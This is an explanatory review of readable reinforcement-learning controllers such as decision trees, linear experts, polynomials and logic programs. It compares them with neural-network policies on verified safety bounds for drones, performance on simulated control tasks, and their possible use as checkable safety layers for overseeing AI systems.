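### Checking trees while networks fly the drones

Farooq and Iqbal checked 18 properties of their drone trees, and the trees met 16, including all five safety properties. The probability of a collision, for example, was 0.3%, below the 1% limit. The trees didn't meet the other two properties because the drones captured every target within 200 steps less often than required and didn't specialise enough in different roles.

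In this study the networks still fly the drones, so fidelity matters. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the networks' collision probability is at most the trees' probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement:

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. The bound would stay below 1% only if the trees disagreed with the networks no more than about once in 29,000 decisions. Farooq and Iqbal instead simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and found that the safety figures they compared were within 0.6 percentage points of those for the trees.

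Using the trees to control the drones would remove this gap but not the other approximations. To avoid modelling the whole team at once, Farooq and Iqbal calculate the collision risk for each pair of drones and add the results. They estimate how the remaining drones behave from 1,000 recorded episodes. In their worst-case estimate, errors in this step could add 1.68 percentage points for a team of seven. That alone exceeds the 1% limit, although they say the total remains well below it. The results also apply only to a simple grid world in which drones start at random positions.

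### What readable controllers lose

*SMOSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2025) trains a readable controller directly, without copying a network. The controller contains eight "experts", each a linear formula that turns the state into forces. At each step, a router, also made of linear formulas, scores the experts and puts the highest-scoring one in control.

They compared this controller with neural networks trained by the same algorithm on six simulated bodies. The medium networks have about as many parameters as the readable controller, and the large ones have about 70,000 or more.

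| Task | Readable controller | Medium network | Large network | Readable as share of large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,224 | 2,636 | 107% |
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 4,021 | 4,358 | 97% |
| Swimmer | 45 | 72 | 69 | 66% |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 8,992 | 11,810 | 62% |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,894 | 5,255 | 62% |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −4.0 | −3.8 | – |

The controller's weights are visible, but their purpose isn't always clear. In Reacher, where a jointed arm has to touch a target, some of the experts push the arm away from the target. Vincze and colleagues suggest that one of these experts is probably building momentum for a later move.

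In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) use polynomials instead. They train a network, then approximate its actions with a sum of simple terms, such as products of up to three state variables. On a task where a cart must swing a pole upright, a polynomial with at most 55 coefficients did about as well as a network with 4,674 parameters, and gave smoother control.

The method worked less well on a policy that reduces drag on a cylinder in a flowing fluid. The network cut drag by 8.7%, the polynomial by only 3.7%. The network switched almost instantly between the two extreme actions, while the polynomial changed gradually and so used weak actions across too wide a range of states. This is direct evidence that a policy with abrupt changes can be hard for a simple surrogate to copy. However, a tree might have fitted the jump better, because its output also jumps. The polynomial also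 drifted into states that its training data covered poorly, so Zolman and colleagues think different data might help.

Return doesn't capture everything that is lost when a surrogate replaces the original policy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a tree of depth seven balanced a pole as reliably as the original network, partly because it could split on a combination of the pole's angle and angular velocity. But the tree kept reversing the force on the cart, while the network's control was smooth. Those reversals could cause serious wear on real hardware.

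### Whether hard tasks keep their opaque agents

If readable controllers lose the most performance on the hardest tasks, developers would use them for easy work and keep opaque networks for the rest, so the selection effect could return in another form. A developer who accepted a performance loss of at most 10% against the large network would choose Vincze and colleagues' controller for Hopper and Walker2d, but not for Swimmer, HalfCheetah or Ant.

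These tasks don't clearly get harder in that order, though. Walker2d and HalfCheetah have the same number of inputs and actions, yet the controller keeps 97% of the large network's return on Walker2d and 62% on HalfCheetah. Another measure of difficulty is how much more a large network earns than a small one. On HalfCheetah, the large network earned 64% more than one with 372 parameters, which fits the worry. But on Walker2d, it earned 47% more than a similarly small network, and the readable controller nearly matched the large one. On Ant, part of the loss came from three of the ten training runs going badly, so the controller's form may not be the main limit.

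The choice of readable model matters too. On Walker2d, Ringer and Tokic's pruned trees kept only 46% of their network's return, while the linear experts kept 97% of theirs. But on Swimmer, the trees matched their network and the linear experts fell well short of theirs. A developer who tried only one kind of model could wrongly conclude that a task needs an opaque agent.

Other readable controllers match or beat neural networks. *BASIL* (2025) evolves short sets of rules that perform as well as deep reinforcement learning on most of the control tasks tested. *Neural DNF-MT* (Baugh, Dickens and Russo, 2025) trains networks that translate directly into logic programs and perform about as well as competing black-box methods. People can also edit the logic and put it back into the network, which would let an overseer correct a bad rule.

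When a readable program outscores a neural network, the result needs as much scrutiny as when it loses. On Swimmer, readable programs from earlier work scored about 280, while the best neural network in Vincze and colleagues' comparison scored 93. But Ringer and Tokic's network scored 355, so the 93 probably reflects poor training more than a limit on what networks can do.

None of these benchmarks measures risk, so even if simpler policies consistently did worse on hard tasks, that wouldn't show that the remaining opaque agents are the dangerous ones. Developers might accept a larger loss of performance where mistakes could kill someone, which would work against the selection effect. They would also have to check that the readable controller causes less harm, since its rules could be easy to read and still make a car brake too late.

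Replacing language-model agents with readable controllers isn't yet realistic. The readable controllers discussed here move simulated bodies or solve similarly well-defined tasks, and none can write software or carry out open-ended instructions. Language-model agents may well include some of the agents that most need oversight.

A readable model can still control part of a system. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* suggests that in a self-driving car, a neural network could interpret the scene while a decision tree acts as a safety layer for planning the car's path. A solver could check the tree without analysing the network, but the proof would depend on the network describing the road correctly. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian, the car can hit that person even when the tree follows its rules.
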